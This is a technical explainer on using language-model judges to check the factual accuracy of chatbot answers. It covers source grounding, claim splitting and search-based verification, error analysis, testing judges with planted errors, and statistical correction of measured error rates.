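To check an answer's grounding, the judge needs the text that the answer was supposed to follow, and a similar document is not a safe substitute. When Kumar and colleagues gave Gemini another question's source, its recall rose from 61% to 76%, but only because it flagged more of everything. False alarms rose from 12.4 to 20.9 per error-free answer. With the right source, recall was 92% and false alarms fell to 7.5. The false-alarm counts are high partly because they combine the complaints from three runs.

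The judge may not need the whole source. In a test on 166 answers, the three source sentences closest to each claim made up 11% of the text, and Gemini kept 98% of its recall when given only those. False alarms rose from 3.36 to 3.73 per error-free answer, so the result missed Kumar and colleagues' standard. Removing those sentences and leaving the rest nearly tripled the false alarms, while adding up to ten irrelevant documents to the full source lowered recall by only 2 to 5 points. When it is unclear which passages matter, it is therefore safer to include too many than to leave out one that matters.

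Giving the judge the source's original wording works better than giving it a summary. When Gemini had to restate the source before judging, its accuracy on long documents fell from 70.0% to 66.5%, even though most of the restatements were faithful.

The judge's instructions should define what counts as an error, because doing so removed more false alarms in these tests than any other change. They should also require a citation for every complaint, so that a person can check it quickly. Numbering the source sentences and asking the judge for the relevant number reduced false alarms from 3.36 to 2.88 per error-free answer and lowered recall by half a point. If it matters that an answer leaves out doubt or attribution found in the source, Kwon's results suggest asking the judge about it explicitly.

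The judge's prompt should include a reference answer when only one answer is right, but not when many would be acceptable. It should omit the name of the model that wrote the answer being judged, because the healthcare review by Li and colleagues recommends hiding it to reduce favoritism toward related models.

A judge without any source is best suited to well-known facts that have not changed since its training. Sensible choices include a model from a different family than the one that wrote the answer and a model that does well on questions answered from memory. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), a set of factual accuracy tests, scores answering from memory separately from search and grounding, and that separate score is more useful here than an overall average. The instructions should also allow the judge to abstain, although a judge with a false memory may not do so. Someone has to find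 evidence before the judge checks obscure or recent facts.

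## Checking claim by claim with search, and where errors arise

A judge does much better when it is given the source, but most chatbot answers come without one, so a program has to find the evidence. The program usually splits the answer into claims, searches for evidence on each, asks a judge whether the evidence supports the claim, and combines the verdicts into a score. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) used this procedure to check model-written biographies against Wikipedia, and many later methods vary its steps.

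Suppose someone asks a chatbot about the Tarn Mill Museum, an invented village museum, and gets this answer:

> The Tarn Mill Museum opened in 1974 and is free to enter. Its director, Ruth Calder, had the waterwheel restored because of the 2015 flood. The clock in the entrance hall came from the village school.

Two things in it are false. Calder retired last year, and she had the wheel restored in 2012, three years before the flood. The rest is true, although no web page mentions where the clock came from. A careless check might go like this:

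| Claim | True? | What the search finds | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Tarn Mill Museum opened in 1974. | Yes | The museum's history page | Supported |
| The Tarn Mill Museum is free to enter. | Yes | The museum's page for visitors | Supported |
| Ruth Calder is the director of the Tarn Mill Museum. | No | An old staff page | Supported |
| Ruth Calder had the Tarn Mill Museum's waterwheel restored because of the 2015 flood. | No | A page on the 2012 restoration and another on the flood | Supported |
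| The clock in the entrance hall of the Tarn Mill Museum came from the village school. | Yes | Nothing relevant | Unsupported |

### Splitting the answer into claims

Splitting an answer into small claims makes errors easier to locate. Min and colleagues found that 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported facts, so one verdict per sentence would not have shown which facts were unsupported.

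But splitting can also remove the error. If a program splits the waterwheel sentence into "Calder had the waterwheel restored" and "There was a flood in 2015", both claims are true and the false connection between them is gone. *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) gives a real example, a statement that winning a 1968 karate championship "solidified" Chuck Norris's reputation as one of the world's best martial artists. A checker can confirm the victory and the reputation without confirming that one led to the other.

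*Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues, 2026) compared two sets of instructions for splitting sentences into claims. The same small Llama model followed each set to split sentences from biographies written by ChatGPT, and a second model checked the claims. A sentence passed only if all its claims passed. Balanced accuracy was 72.6% with FActScore's instructions, which produced about 11 claims per sentence, and 82.3% with VeriScore's, which produced about three. On sentences from the search-based chatbot Perplexity, the gap in accuracy was only 2.5 points.

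Part of the reason may be that each extra claim gives the checker another chance to reject a true sentence by mistake. If a checker correctly passes 95% of true claims and its mistakes are independent, a true sentence has a 0.95<sup>3</sup>, or 86%, chance of passing when the program splits it into three claims, but only a 0.95<sup>11</sup>, or 57%, chance when the program splits it into eleven.

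*The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) reports that fine splitting did help when each part had its own matching evidence and the verdicts on the parts were reliable, but otherwise made no difference or did harm. A reasonable default is VeriScore's rule that each claim should describe a single event or state, with the time and place that identify it. The claim should also keep any cause it states. *The Warrant Gap* (2026) also recommends scoring the retrieved passages again against the full original claim. In the museum example, that would give the checker another chance to detect that no page connects the restoration with the flood.

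Splitting an answer into claims also involves choosing which statements to leave unchecked. FActScore's method extracts everything, which works for biographies because they consist mostly of facts. VeriScore's method leaves out advice, opinions and fiction. If the museum answer had also called the village charming, a method that extracts everything might have counted that as an unsupported fact.

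### Restoring the missing context

Each claim has to make sense by itself, because the search program and the judge may be given nothing else. The claim "The clock in the entrance hall came from the village school" doesn't name the museum, so the search could return a page about another museum's clock, and the judge might then accept the claim based on evidence about the wrong clock.

VeriScore's splitter receives up to three sentences before the current one and one after it, so it can replace pronouns such as "its" with names. This doesn't always work. Song and colleagues found a claim about "a systematic review" on nicotine that didn't identify the review, so the annotators couldn't check it.

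When rewriting a claim, the splitter may insert a wrong name or an extra detail, so that the judge checks a claim the answer didn't make. Magomere and colleagues require every claim to follow from the original sentence, and a person can test this by comparing a sample of claims with their source sentences.

### Searching and choosing passages

A fixed source such as Wikipedia is fairly consistent and makes results easier to reproduce, but it omits many obscure subjects, such as most village museums. The open web covers more, but some of its pages are wrong or contradict one another. FActScore counts a fact as correct if its chosen source, Wikipedia, supports it, so its scores are only as good a guide to truth as Wikipedia is.

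VeriScore sends the claim itself to Google, which is the simplest query. This works well when a page states the fact in similar words. But a claim such as "the founder of the museum was born in France" may need two searches, one for the founder's name and another for the birthplace.

VeriScore shows the judge up to ten search results, but only the title, link and short excerpt from each. People who checked such results found that the first one supported or contradicted the claim 35.6% of the time and the last one 13.3%. Later results were still useful, but an excerpt often lacks the background needed to judge a complicated claim.

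The old staff page causes a different problem, because the search found the right person and the judge read the page correctly, but the page was out of date. Showing the judge each page's date and asking whether the claim holds today would help. Always preferring the newest page would not help, because an old history of the museum may be the best source for its opening year.

### Giving each claim a verdict

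A judge can label each claim "supported" or "unsupported", or it can have a third label for claims that the evidence doesn't settle. Two labels are simpler, and the models Song and colleagues tested did worse with three, but two labels don't distinguish false claims from unconfirmed ones.

The "unsupported" category can consist almost entirely of unconfirmed claims. Song and colleagues had people check 320 claims against Google results, and they found 176 supported, 9 contradicted and 135 inconclusive. Only 9 of the 144 "unsupported" claims, or 6%, conflicted with the evidence. For example, VeriScore's judge marked as unsupported the claim that Japanese people knew tigers as stuffed animals before the Meiji era, which began in 1868. No search result mentioned both the tigers and the period, and when Song and colleagues searched further, they found nothing for or against the claim. The museum's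 clock is a similar case. Counting unsupported claims as errors will therefore include many that may be true.

A judge can also make the opposite error and pass a compound claim because part of it matches the evidence. The pages in the museum example mention Calder, the waterwheel and the flood, so the claim looks familiar, but their dates rule out the stated cause. Song and colleagues require the evidence to support every part of a claim. Asking the judge to quote the words that support each part, and the connection between the parts, makes missing support easier to see.

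### Turning verdicts into a score

FActScore is the share of supported claims in an answer, averaged over all the answers:

score of one answer = supported claims / all claims

The careless check gives the museum answer 4/5, or 80%, although only three of the five claims are true. If the checker had found the current staff page and rejected the claim about Calder's job, the score would have been 60%, which is correct. Two of the five verdicts would still have been wrong, but the errors would have canceled out.

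Min and colleagues saw the same effect in practice. ChatGPT was better at judging individual facts than a checker based on a small Llama model. But ChatGPT's mistakes were mostly in accepting unsupported facts, so it scored a set of biographies at 65.1%, compared with 58.3% from human annotators. The Llama checker made mistakes in both directions, which largely cancelled out, and its score was 58.7%. A checker can therefore be good at measuring a model's average accuracy but poor at finding the errors in a particular answer.

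The formula gives every claim the same weight, whether it concerns a clock or a drug dose. It also ignores questions that the model declined to answer, and a model can raise its score by saying less. VeriScore corrects for short answers by combining precision, P, with a form of recall, R:

P = supported claims / all claims

R = supported claims / K, up to a maximum of 1

score = 2PR / (P + R)

K is the typical number of claims in answers to that kind of question. If K is 8, the museum answer has a precision of 80%, a recall of 50% and a score of 62%. This recall measures how much an answer contains, not how many errors a checker finds. Song and colleagues acknowledge that the correction can penalize a short but complete answer. Researchers still use the method with newer judges, such as GPT-5 in *Only Say What You Know* (2026).

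### Letting one model run the whole check

Checking each claim separately may repeat searches, such as looking up the same museum five times. *VeriFastScore* (2025) speeds up VeriScore by collecting evidence for whole sentences and having a trained model extract and check the claims together. *EAVer* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) trains one model to control the search as well. The model groups claims about the same subject, searches only when it is uncertain about a claim in the group, and keeps a short note of what it finds for later claims. Claude Opus 4.8, which had access to the correct labels, wrote the 1,447 worked examples used in training.

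The table shows results on FaStFact-Bench, a set of 6,954 claims with human labels. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for supported and unsupported claims. The number of searches is averaged over this set and a second one.

| Checker | Searches per answer | Macro-F1 | Unsupported claims passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 0 | 54.3% | 90% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 72.2% | 42% |
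| FActScore's method | 35.9 | 64.6% | 47% |
| VeriScore's method | 19.2 | 60.9% | 50% |
| VeriFastScore's method | 15.6 | 65.0% | 36% |
| EAVer, built on Qwen3-8B | 3.1 | 74.1% | 36% |

EAVer used about a fifth as many searches as VeriFastScore, and training greatly improved the small model it was built on. It still marked 36% of the unsupported claims as supported, and 42% on the second set. The second set is weaker evidence because its labels came from VeriScore, not people.

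The comparison with older methods is also uneven. Zheng and colleagues scored a verdict only if the checker had extracted a claim worded much like one in the labeled set. EAVer's claims matched far more often than FActScore's, so their macro-F1 scores cover different sets of claims. Claude Opus 4.8 came close to EAVer without search, perhaps because many of the claims concern well-known facts.

The model sometimes found the right page but still misjudged the claim. Zheng and colleagues use the example of a claim that Einstein won the Nobel Prize in 1922. A page may mention both the 1921 prize and its presentation in 1922, which makes the year easy to misread. They collected 794 cases in which the model had found enough evidence but misjudged at least one claim, corrected only the verdicts, and trained the model further on pairs of original and corrected answers. In a version built on Qwen2.5-7B,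 this reduced the share of unsupported claims that the model wrongly accepted on the second set from 38.5% to 34.2%. Because the training targeted verdicts and not searches, some of the earlier errors were probably failures to read the evidence correctly.

### Errors made with the evidence in hand

Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, measured such failures directly by recording what happened to the evidence at each step. Of their 293 human-labeled claims, 193 came from FEVER and FEVER 2.0, which are based on Wikipedia, and 100 were real-world claims from AVeriTeC, which uses evidence from the web. The judge, a small open model (Qwen 3.5 with 9 billion parameters), read up to eight passages and decided whether they supported the claim, refuted it or contained too little information. For AVeriTeC, it could also answer that the evidence conflicted.

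They first made the evidence easy to find by searching only passages that the original annotators had selected. The two Wikipedia collections held 46 and 52 passages, and each AVeriTeC claim had its own collection of one to ten short items. A single search by keywords and by meaning found all the evidence for 226 of the 228 claims that had any. This is little evidence of search quality, since there was almost nothing else to find, but it means that most of the remaining errors arose after the search.

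The final verdicts were right for 81% of the FEVER claims, 74% of the FEVER 2.0 claims and 65% of the AVeriTeC claims. The most common error on claims with evidence was a verdict of too little information when people had labeled the claim as supported or refuted. This happened 34 times, and the judge had the complete evidence in 33 of those cases. It abstained in 15 of the 33. In the other 18, it gave a different verdict, but automatic rules overturned it.

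One of the 18 was the claim that Labor Day is incapable of honoring workers' contributions to the country's prosperity. The search found a sentence saying that the holiday honors those contributions. The judge marked the sentence as refuting the claim and reached the same conclusion in its written reasoning, but entered "supported" as its verdict. The program required at least one supporting passage for that verdict and there was none, so it changed the verdict to "not enough information". Anyone who saw only the final result would have blamed the search for the judge's error.

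The same contradiction between reasoning and verdict occurred in five of the 18 cases. The rule correctly rejected these replies but should not have treated them as a lack of evidence. In all five, taking the verdict from the judge's marks on the passages would have given the right answer.

In ten of the other cases, the rules removed a correct verdict by the judge. Seven of these losses came from a rule that required a second check of who had said what whenever a claim contained a word such as "said" or "declared". The rule also applied to the claim that 35% of revenue goes to states, because the program mistook the noun "states" for a verb. Together, the rules reduced the number of correct verdicts on AVeriTeC from 71 to 65. They did almost no harm on the Wikipedia claims, and they are useful because a verdict without a supporting passage is hard for a reader to trust.

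The judge's own 15 abstentions are less clearly mistakes. One claim was that *Conquest of the Planet of the Apes* is a horror film, but the passage described it as science fiction. The annotators marked the claim as refuted, while the judge abstained. In four cases, the evidence traced a claim to a satirical or fabricated source, but the judge did not treat this as proof that the claim was false. In another, it failed to calculate a percentage from two numbers in the text. Telling the judge which inferences it may make would probably settle some of these cases.

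Other judges also abstained often. When Pavlíček and colleagues gave ten models identical passages, the models and their rules reported too little information for 17 to 82 of the 215 claims labeled as supported or refuted. The small Qwen judge abstained least often, and much larger Qwen models abstained more. Nobody checked whether the passages contained all the evidence needed, so some abstentions may have been justified.

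### Searching millions of passages

Pavlíček and colleagues then repeated the test with full collections of 20.8 million passages for the Wikipedia claims and 55 million passages from archived web pages for the AVeriTeC claims. They kept the same judge, claims and limit of eight passages.

| Dataset | Accuracy, selected evidence | Accuracy, full collection | Complete evidence reached the judge, selected | Complete evidence reached the judge, full |
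|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 81% | 62% | 65 of 66 | 54 of 66 |
| FEVER 2.0 | 74% | 57% | 62 of 62 | 55 of 62 |
| AVeriTeC | 65% | 36% | 99 of 100 | 6 of 99 |

For AVeriTeC, the last two columns measure different things because the selected evidence consisted of the annotators' own answers to questions about the claim, while the full collection contained web pages they had cited. For 60 of the 99 claims, the collection was missing at least one of those pages, so no search of it could have found every cited page.

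Accuracy fell by 17 to 29 points. On the Wikipedia claims, the loss came from the 65 labeled "not enough information", where correct verdicts fell from 49 to 14. The system judged 101 of the 128 claims with evidence correctly in both tests, so missed evidence does not explain the loss. The selected collections often contained nothing on the subject of the "not enough information" claims, which made it easy to abstain. The full Wikipedia contained related pages, and the judge drew firm conclusions from them. Nobody checked those conclusions, so some may be right and the labels wrong.

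More elaborate searching did not recover the loss. One method had the model judge whether the evidence was sufficient and search again if it wasn't. Another planned a list of questions first, and a third let the model choose its own search tools. In the first run with the full collections, their accuracy ranged from 5 points below to 6 points above that of a single search, and none of the differences was clearly larger than chance could explain. In a later run, the method that checked whether the evidence was sufficient gained 1 to 4 points. On 714 new Wikipedia claims, letting the model choose its tools was 1.5 points less accurate than a single search, a difference that could also be due to chance. It used nearly nine model calls per claim instead of about one.

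These results come from one small model, and a stronger one might plan its searches better. Pavlíček and colleagues had also used the 293 claims while developing the system. Repeating identical requests with the selected evidence changed 20 of the 293 verdicts. The collections were fixed, so the experiments don't show how the system would handle outdated pages on the open web.

### Why another study found more missing evidence

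Shukla, Dutta and Bhattacharyya (2025), in *Recon, Answer, Verify*, attributed most failures to missing evidence. In their system, one model asks questions about a claim, a second answers them from a supplied text, and a third gives a verdict based on the questions and answers. Three people reviewed 180 of its wrong verdicts. The published percentages match 105 of these cases, on which all three agreed:

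- insufficient evidence: 59% (62 cases)
- a wrong answer to a question: 24% (25 cases)
- a poor question: 14% (15 cases)
- a wrong conclusion from the answers: 3% (3 cases)

The system did not search, because every claim came with its evidence. The 59% is therefore the share of these failures in which the supplied text did not settle the claim, not a measure of how often a search fails. For one of the datasets, Shukla and colleagues had also deleted the fact-checkers' commentary and conclusions from the articles. The selected evidence Pavlíček and colleagues used for AVeriTeC was more helpful, since an annotator's answer could contain the conclusion.

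The two studies also define sufficient evidence differently. Pavlíček and colleagues counted the evidence as complete if it included everything the original annotators had recorded. Shukla and colleagues asked reviewers to find the cause of each failure. If a passage calls a film science fiction and the claim calls it horror, the first method would count the evidence as complete and the verdict as wrong, while a reviewer who agreed with the judge's caution would record insufficient evidence.

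The choice of collection matters at least as much. With the selected evidence, the system made 62 errors on claims that had evidence, and in two of them (3%) some of the evidence didn't reach the judge. With the full collections, this happened in 68 of 90 errors (76%). Shukla and colleagues' 59% lies between the two. Missing evidence may not have caused all 68 errors, because another page may have contained the same facts. Someone building a checker can't apply either study's figures to a different collection.

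### Telling a search failure from a reading failure

To find the cause of errors in their own system, builders need to save the search results, the passages shown to the judge, the judge's reply and the final verdict for each claim. A person can then examine a sample of wrong verdicts, first checking whether each claim still means what the answer said. If it does, the person reads the passages before the judge's reply, so that the judge's explanation does not influence them.

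| What the person finds | Where the error arose | What to change |
|---|---|---|
| The claim differs in meaning from the answer | Splitting | Keep more context, or also check the whole sentence |
| The passages settle the claim, but the judge got it wrong | Reading | Clarify the instructions or try another judge |
| The judge got it right, but the final verdict is wrong | Automatic rules | Correct or remove the rule |
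| Only a search result that the judge did not see settles the claim | Selection | Rank the passages differently or show more of them |
| Only a page that the search missed settles the claim | Search | Improve the queries or enlarge the collection |
| No available page settles the claim | Missing evidence | Report the claim as undecided |

Outdated pages are easy to misclassify because their passages seem to settle the claim. The person classifying them has to look for a newer page whenever the fact could have changed.

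A second test is to give the judge passages that a person has chosen and see whether its wrong verdict becomes correct. If it does, the search or the selection of passages was probably at fault. If it doesn't, the judge is misreading the evidence. Each version should be run several times, since a verdict can change by chance.

In the museum example, seeing the current staff page should lead the judge to reject the claim that Calder is the director, which would show that the original error was a search failure. The judge already had the dates of the restoration and the flood, so its verdict on the waterwheel was a reading failure, and more searching would be unlikely to fix it. To check the claim about the clock, someone would have to call the museum.

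## Testing a judge before relying on its verdicts

Measuring how often a judge is wrong requires testing it on answers whose correctness is already known. Planting errors in correct answers usually takes much less work than finding and labeling real errors.

### Damaging correct answers by degrees

Gharsallah, Robaldo and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust the Judges?*, describe experiments from 2025 in which a program damaged correct answers in four increasing degrees. A good checker should give each version a lower score than the one before. The program works as follows:

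1. A language model rewrites the correct answer in slightly different words. This version, A0, should get full marks.
2. A grammar parser marks phrases that carry facts, such as dates, numbers and descriptions, but leaves the subject of each sentence alone.
3. The program drops any marked phrase that shares a meaningful word with the question.
4. A language model ranks the remaining phrases by importance, and the program keeps roughly the top 80%.
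5. The program divides those phrases into four groups, each with a mix of important and minor facts.
6. A language model replaces one group with plausible falsehoods to make A1, another to make A2, and so on up to A4. Each version keeps the earlier errors.

One of the questions was "Who did the United States win its independence from?" The correct answer describes the Fourth of July holiday, and the program damaged it like this:

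| Version | New changes |
|---|---|
| A0 | None: Congress adopted the Declaration of Independence on July 4, 1776, ending British rule |
| A1 | July 4 becomes August 5 |
| A2 | 1776 becomes 1781, and a vote "two days earlier" becomes "several days earlier" |
| A3 | The federal holiday becomes "an unofficial event", the adoption becomes "a proposal", and the vote moves from July 2 to August 2 |
| A4 | The new nation becomes the "United States of the Colonies", and British rule becomes Spanish rule |

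A judge can reject A1 without knowing any history, because the text contradicts itself. It still calls the holiday the Fourth of July and puts the vote on July 2, "two days earlier" than August 5. But A1 to A3 all answer the question correctly, since Britain isn't changed to Spain until A4. Whether a judge should mark them down depends on its instructions, which in this experiment were to penalize any inaccuracy.

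The versions also differ more in how many errors they contain than in how serious those errors are. The program shuffles the groups, so the change to Spanish rule could just as well have come first.

### Direct judges and claim-based methods

Gharsallah and colleagues made five versions of the answer to each of 100 questions that people had typed into Google. Six open models acted as direct judges. Each was given the question, the reference answer and one version, and scored that version's factual correctness from 1 to 5.

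The claim-based methods split the text into claims and checked them against the reference. One method, the factual correctness measure from RAGAS, a toolkit for testing systems that answer from retrieved documents, used GPT-4o mini for both steps. The others used an open model to split the text and a small entailment model to check the claims. An entailment model decides whether one text follows from another.

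Kendall's tau measures how well the scores follow the intended order. Five versions make ten pairs, and if there are no ties:

tau = (pairs in which the more damaged version scores higher − pairs in which it scores lower) / 10

A perfect checker gets −1. One that reverses a single pair gets (1 − 9) / 10, or −0.8.

| Method | Model | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|
| Direct judge | Prometheus 2 7B | −0.70 |
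| Direct judge | Qwen 2.5 7B | −0.72 |
| Direct judge | Mistral Small 3.1 24B | −0.76 |
| Direct judge | Gemma 3 4B | −0.79 |
| Direct judge | Phi-4 14B | −0.81 |
| Direct judge | Llama 3.3 70B | −0.86 |
| Claims and entailment model | Llama 3.3 70B | −0.94 |
| Claims, RAGAS | GPT-4o mini | −0.95 |
| Claims and entailment model | Gemma 3 12B | −0.96 |

Every claim-based method did better than every direct judge. Llama 3.3 70B was tested in both roles, and its result improved from −0.86 as a direct judge to −0.94 when it only split the text into claims and the entailment model gave the verdicts.

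The test probably exaggerates the advantage of claim-based scoring over direct judging. It damages an answer by changing more and more facts, and a claim-based score is essentially a count of the facts that still match. A direct judge would lose points for giving more weight to serious errors. The direct judges also had only five scores to choose from, which makes ties more likely.

All the methods were given the correct answer, so the results don't measure how well they would detect errors from memory. The judges are also small or old by the standards of late 2026, and Gharsallah and colleagues did not test models that reason at length before answering.

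A checker with a good tau can still give scores that don't work as verdicts. It could rank all five versions perfectly but give the undamaged one 60%, and anyone who rejected answers below 70% would then reject correct ones. The RAGAS scores did not have this problem, falling on average from about 1 for A0 to about 0.2 for A4, in which roughly a fifth of the facts were still intact. Someone who wants yes-or-no verdicts should choose a cutoff score on some of the questions, then use the others to measure how often the checker rejects A0 and how often it accepts A1.

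### Whether planted errors resemble natural ones

The published evidence doesn't establish Gatti Pinheiro's claim, in a blog post also called *Can We Trust the Judges?*, that the program's errors mimic the way language models really fail. Gharsallah and colleagues had an expert damage the answers to 20 questions by hand, and two evaluators compared the expert's versions with the program's without knowing which was which. In 82.5% of the 80 damaged pairs, neither version was rated better overall, but agreement between the evaluators was very low (kappa 0.11). At best, this shows that a model can plant errors about as well as a person can.

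Some of the planted errors also contradict the rest of the answer, which a model's own mistakes seldom do. In one answer, the program changed the composer of "Jeanie with the Light Brown Hair" from Stephen Foster to Henry Bishop but left Foster as the composer in the next sentence.

*Mycelium* (Belikova and Rykov, 2026), a review of tests for detecting hallucinations, warns that good results on artificial errors may not carry over to natural ones. The risk is especially high for detectors trained on artificial errors. *Annotating and Modeling Fine-grained Factuality in Summarization* (2021) reports that such detectors did very well on new artificial errors, but that improving on these did not necessarily help with the errors in real machine-written summaries.

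The same thing happened with newer models. In *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents*, Qiu, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained two small Qwen3 models on 5,000 pairs of sound and damaged texts. The models improved on new texts damaged in the same way but got worse on English texts from other collections.

The evidence is more encouraging for judges that have had no such training. Qiu and colleagues tested 14 models, without sources, on passages with planted errors. On the English passages, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 85%, GPT-5.4 scored 71% and Llama 3.1 8B scored 55%, with half credit for answering "uncertain". Across the 14 models, these results correlated strongly with success at detecting natural errors.

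That supports using planted errors to weed out poor judges. It gives weaker support for choosing between two good ones, because the models ranged from very small to very large and the large ones tend to do better at everything. A correlation also doesn't mean that judges detect natural and planted errors at the same rate. If every judge found 20 percentage points fewer natural errors than planted ones, the ranking would be the same.

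To estimate a judge's recall, it is better to use errors made by the model whose answers the judge will check than to plant errors. If the model's errors are too rare, a tester can make them more common by withholding a document the model needs to answer. Belikova and Rykov call such errors semi-natural and caution that they overrepresent one kind of failure. JudgeBench also avoided planting errors, by collecting wrong answers to difficult questions.

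The test also needs plenty of sound answers, including harmless rewordings like those in FBI, to measure false alarms.

### Correcting a measured error rate

A tester can calculate a model's true error rate from the share of its answers that a judge flags. The calculation requires the judge's recall and its specificity, which is the share of sound items it leaves alone. The flagged answers consist of the errors that the judge catches and the sound answers that it wrongly flags:

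flagged rate = recall × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives:

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (recall + specificity − 1)

If a judge has a recall of 70% and a specificity of 90%, and it flags 22% of a model's answers as wrong, the model's true error rate is (0.22 + 0.90 − 1) / (0.70 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.12 / 0.60, or 20%. If the judge flags 16% of a second model's answers, that model's true error rate is 0.06 / 0.60, or 10%. The second model therefore makes half as many errors as the first, although the judge flags only about a quarter fewer of its answers.

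In 1978, Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this formula for estimating how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language-model judges, writing it for the share of correct answers instead of the share of errors. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the same derivation.

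The corrected figure is uncertain partly because recall and specificity are themselves estimates. Suppose the tester measured them on 100 faulty and 100 sound answers, and the judge then flagged 22% of 1,000 new ones. The variance formula that Lee and colleagues use gives the corrected error rate of 20% a margin of error of about 9 percentage points. Most of that margin comes from uncertainty about specificity, since four-fifths of the answers are sound. Labeling more sound answers and fewer faulty ones would narrow it a little.

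If the same people had checked 200 random answers and ignored the judge, the margin would have been about 5.5 points. A judge has to be quite accurate to improve on that. Lee and colleagues derive a condition which implies that, at a true error rate of 20%, a judge with equal recall and specificity needs about 89% on each, even if it can grade an unlimited number of answers. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, a collection of human preferences between chatbots, met the condition, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1 mini met it on an easier benchmark.

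The formula is more attractive when a team has many models to test. Checking by hand requires labeling new answers for every model, but the team can reuse the judge's recall and specificity if they stay the same from model to model.

### When the correction makes things worse

A judge's error rates often differ from one model to another. Suppose two models both make errors in 20% of their answers, but the second model's errors are subtler, so the judge catches only 50% of them instead of 70%. If the judge also wrongly flags 10% of each model's correct answers, it flags 22% of the first model's answers and 18% of the second's. If the tester corrects both figures using a recall of 70% and a false-positive rate of 10%, the first model's estimated error rate is 20% and the second's is 13.3%. The correction widens a false gap of 4 points to almost 7.

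Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a much larger distortion in real data. Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B answered the same biology questions, and Gemma's true accuracy was 4.8 points higher. Mistral Large judged the answers. Its balanced accuracy was about 69% on Qwen's answers but only about 55% on Gemma's, barely better than chance.

Mistral's raw verdicts put Gemma 12.7 points behind the other model. Correcting them with the same recall and specificity for both models widened the gap to 33 points, with a margin of error that excluded a Gemma lead. Measuring recall and specificity separately for each model avoided this false certainty, but the result was too imprecise to be useful.

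Another method, known as PPI++, held up better. It takes the rate that people found in a labeled sample of the model's own answers and adjusts it by the judge's verdicts:

estimate = rate in the labeled sample + λ × (judge's rate on all answers − judge's rate on the labeled sample)

The weight λ shrinks toward zero as the judge gets worse, so a bad judge barely changes the human result. PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead in biology, but estimated its lead at 14.9 points. On math questions, where the true difference was 0.3 points, PPI++ came within about a point of it, while the shared correction was off by 9 points.

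Fiedler advises testers to report the judge's recall and specificity for each model, with margins of error, before comparing the models. If these figures clearly differ between models, testers cannot defend applying the same correction to all of them. Even if the figures are similar, a shared correction is not safe when the models are nearly tied.

Relying on planted errors can cause the same kind of bias with a single model. Suppose a judge finds 90% of planted errors but only 60% of natural ones, and wrongly flags 10% of correct answers. If a model gets 20% of its answers wrong, the judge will flag 20% of all its answers, which happens to match the true error rate. A correction based on the planted errors would lower that figure to 12.5%.

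The formula also fails when the judge flags very few answers. At a specificity of 90%, the judge should wrongly flag 10% of sound answers. If it flags only 8% of all answers, the formula gives a negative error rate. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applies the correction to 65,704 verdicts from a judge with a specificity of 96.8%, and sets the result to zero whenever the flagged rate is below 3.2%. This is sensible, but such a zero is weak evidence that the answers had no errors. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge of customer-service style transactions that flagged nothing in a batch where people confirmed 23 defects, a number no formula could recover from zero flags.

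### When errors are rare

If the same judge, with a recall of 70% and a specificity of 90%, checks 1,000 claims of which 20 are false, it flags 14 of the false claims and 98 of the 980 true ones. Its precision is 14 / 112, or 12.5%, so seven of every eight flags are wrong.

The judge is still useful if a person reviews the claims it flags. At the two and a half minutes per sentence that Jain and colleagues' workers needed, checking the 112 flagged claims takes less than five hours, while checking all 1,000 takes more than 40. This review would still miss the six false claims that the judge passed. If a program instead deletes every flagged claim, it removes seven true claims for each false one.

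Sending the 112 flagged claims to a second judge with the same error rates would leave about ten false claims and ten false alarms, if the judges made their mistakes independently. Precision would rise to 50%, but the two judges together would miss half of the false claims. Since judges tend to make the same mistakes, the gain in precision would probably be smaller.

A single judge with 70% recall would need a specificity of about 98.6% to reach the same precision. When errors are rare, it therefore makes sense to focus mainly on reducing false alarms, for example by showing the judge the source.

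When errors are rare, the corrected error rate also depends heavily on the estimate of the judge's specificity. The judge flagged 11.2% of the claims, which the formula correctly converts to an error rate of 2% if the specificity is estimated at 90%. An estimate of 92% would have given 5.2%, and an estimate of 89% would have given 0.3%.

### Letting the judge search or abstain

A judge could pass difficult items to a person, but simply inviting it to answer "uncertain" gives unpredictable results. On the English passages in Qiu and colleagues' test, GPT-5 Mini answered "uncertain" 56% of the time and Gemini 3 Flash less than 1% of the time, although Gemini scored higher.

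Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026), in *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, instead use labeled data to determine how confident a judge must be. The judge reads a question and a short answer and replies "True" or "False". The program looks at the probabilities that the model gave to these two words. A split of 99 to 1 means high confidence, and 55 to 45 means low confidence. Each item then goes through up to three steps:

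1. If the judge is confident enough, the program accepts the verdict.
2. If not, the program searches the web with the question, shows the judge the top three results and asks again. It accepts the new verdict if the judge's confidence passes a second threshold.
3. Otherwise, the judge abstains and the item is left for a person.

To set the two thresholds, the user chooses a maximum error rate for accepted verdicts. The program tries many pairs of thresholds on labeled items and keeps the pair that accepts the most verdicts without exceeding that rate.

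A judge can be lucky on a small sample, so its error rate on the labeled items can understate its true error rate. Badshah and colleagues therefore use the Clopper–Pearson bound, the highest true error rate still reasonably compatible with the observed result. If a judge is wrong 5% of the time, the chance that it gets *n* verdicts in a row right is 0.95<sup>n</sup>, which is 5.1% for 58 verdicts and 4.8% for 59. The 95% upper bound therefore falls below 5% only after 59 accepted verdicts without an error, or after 93 that include one error.

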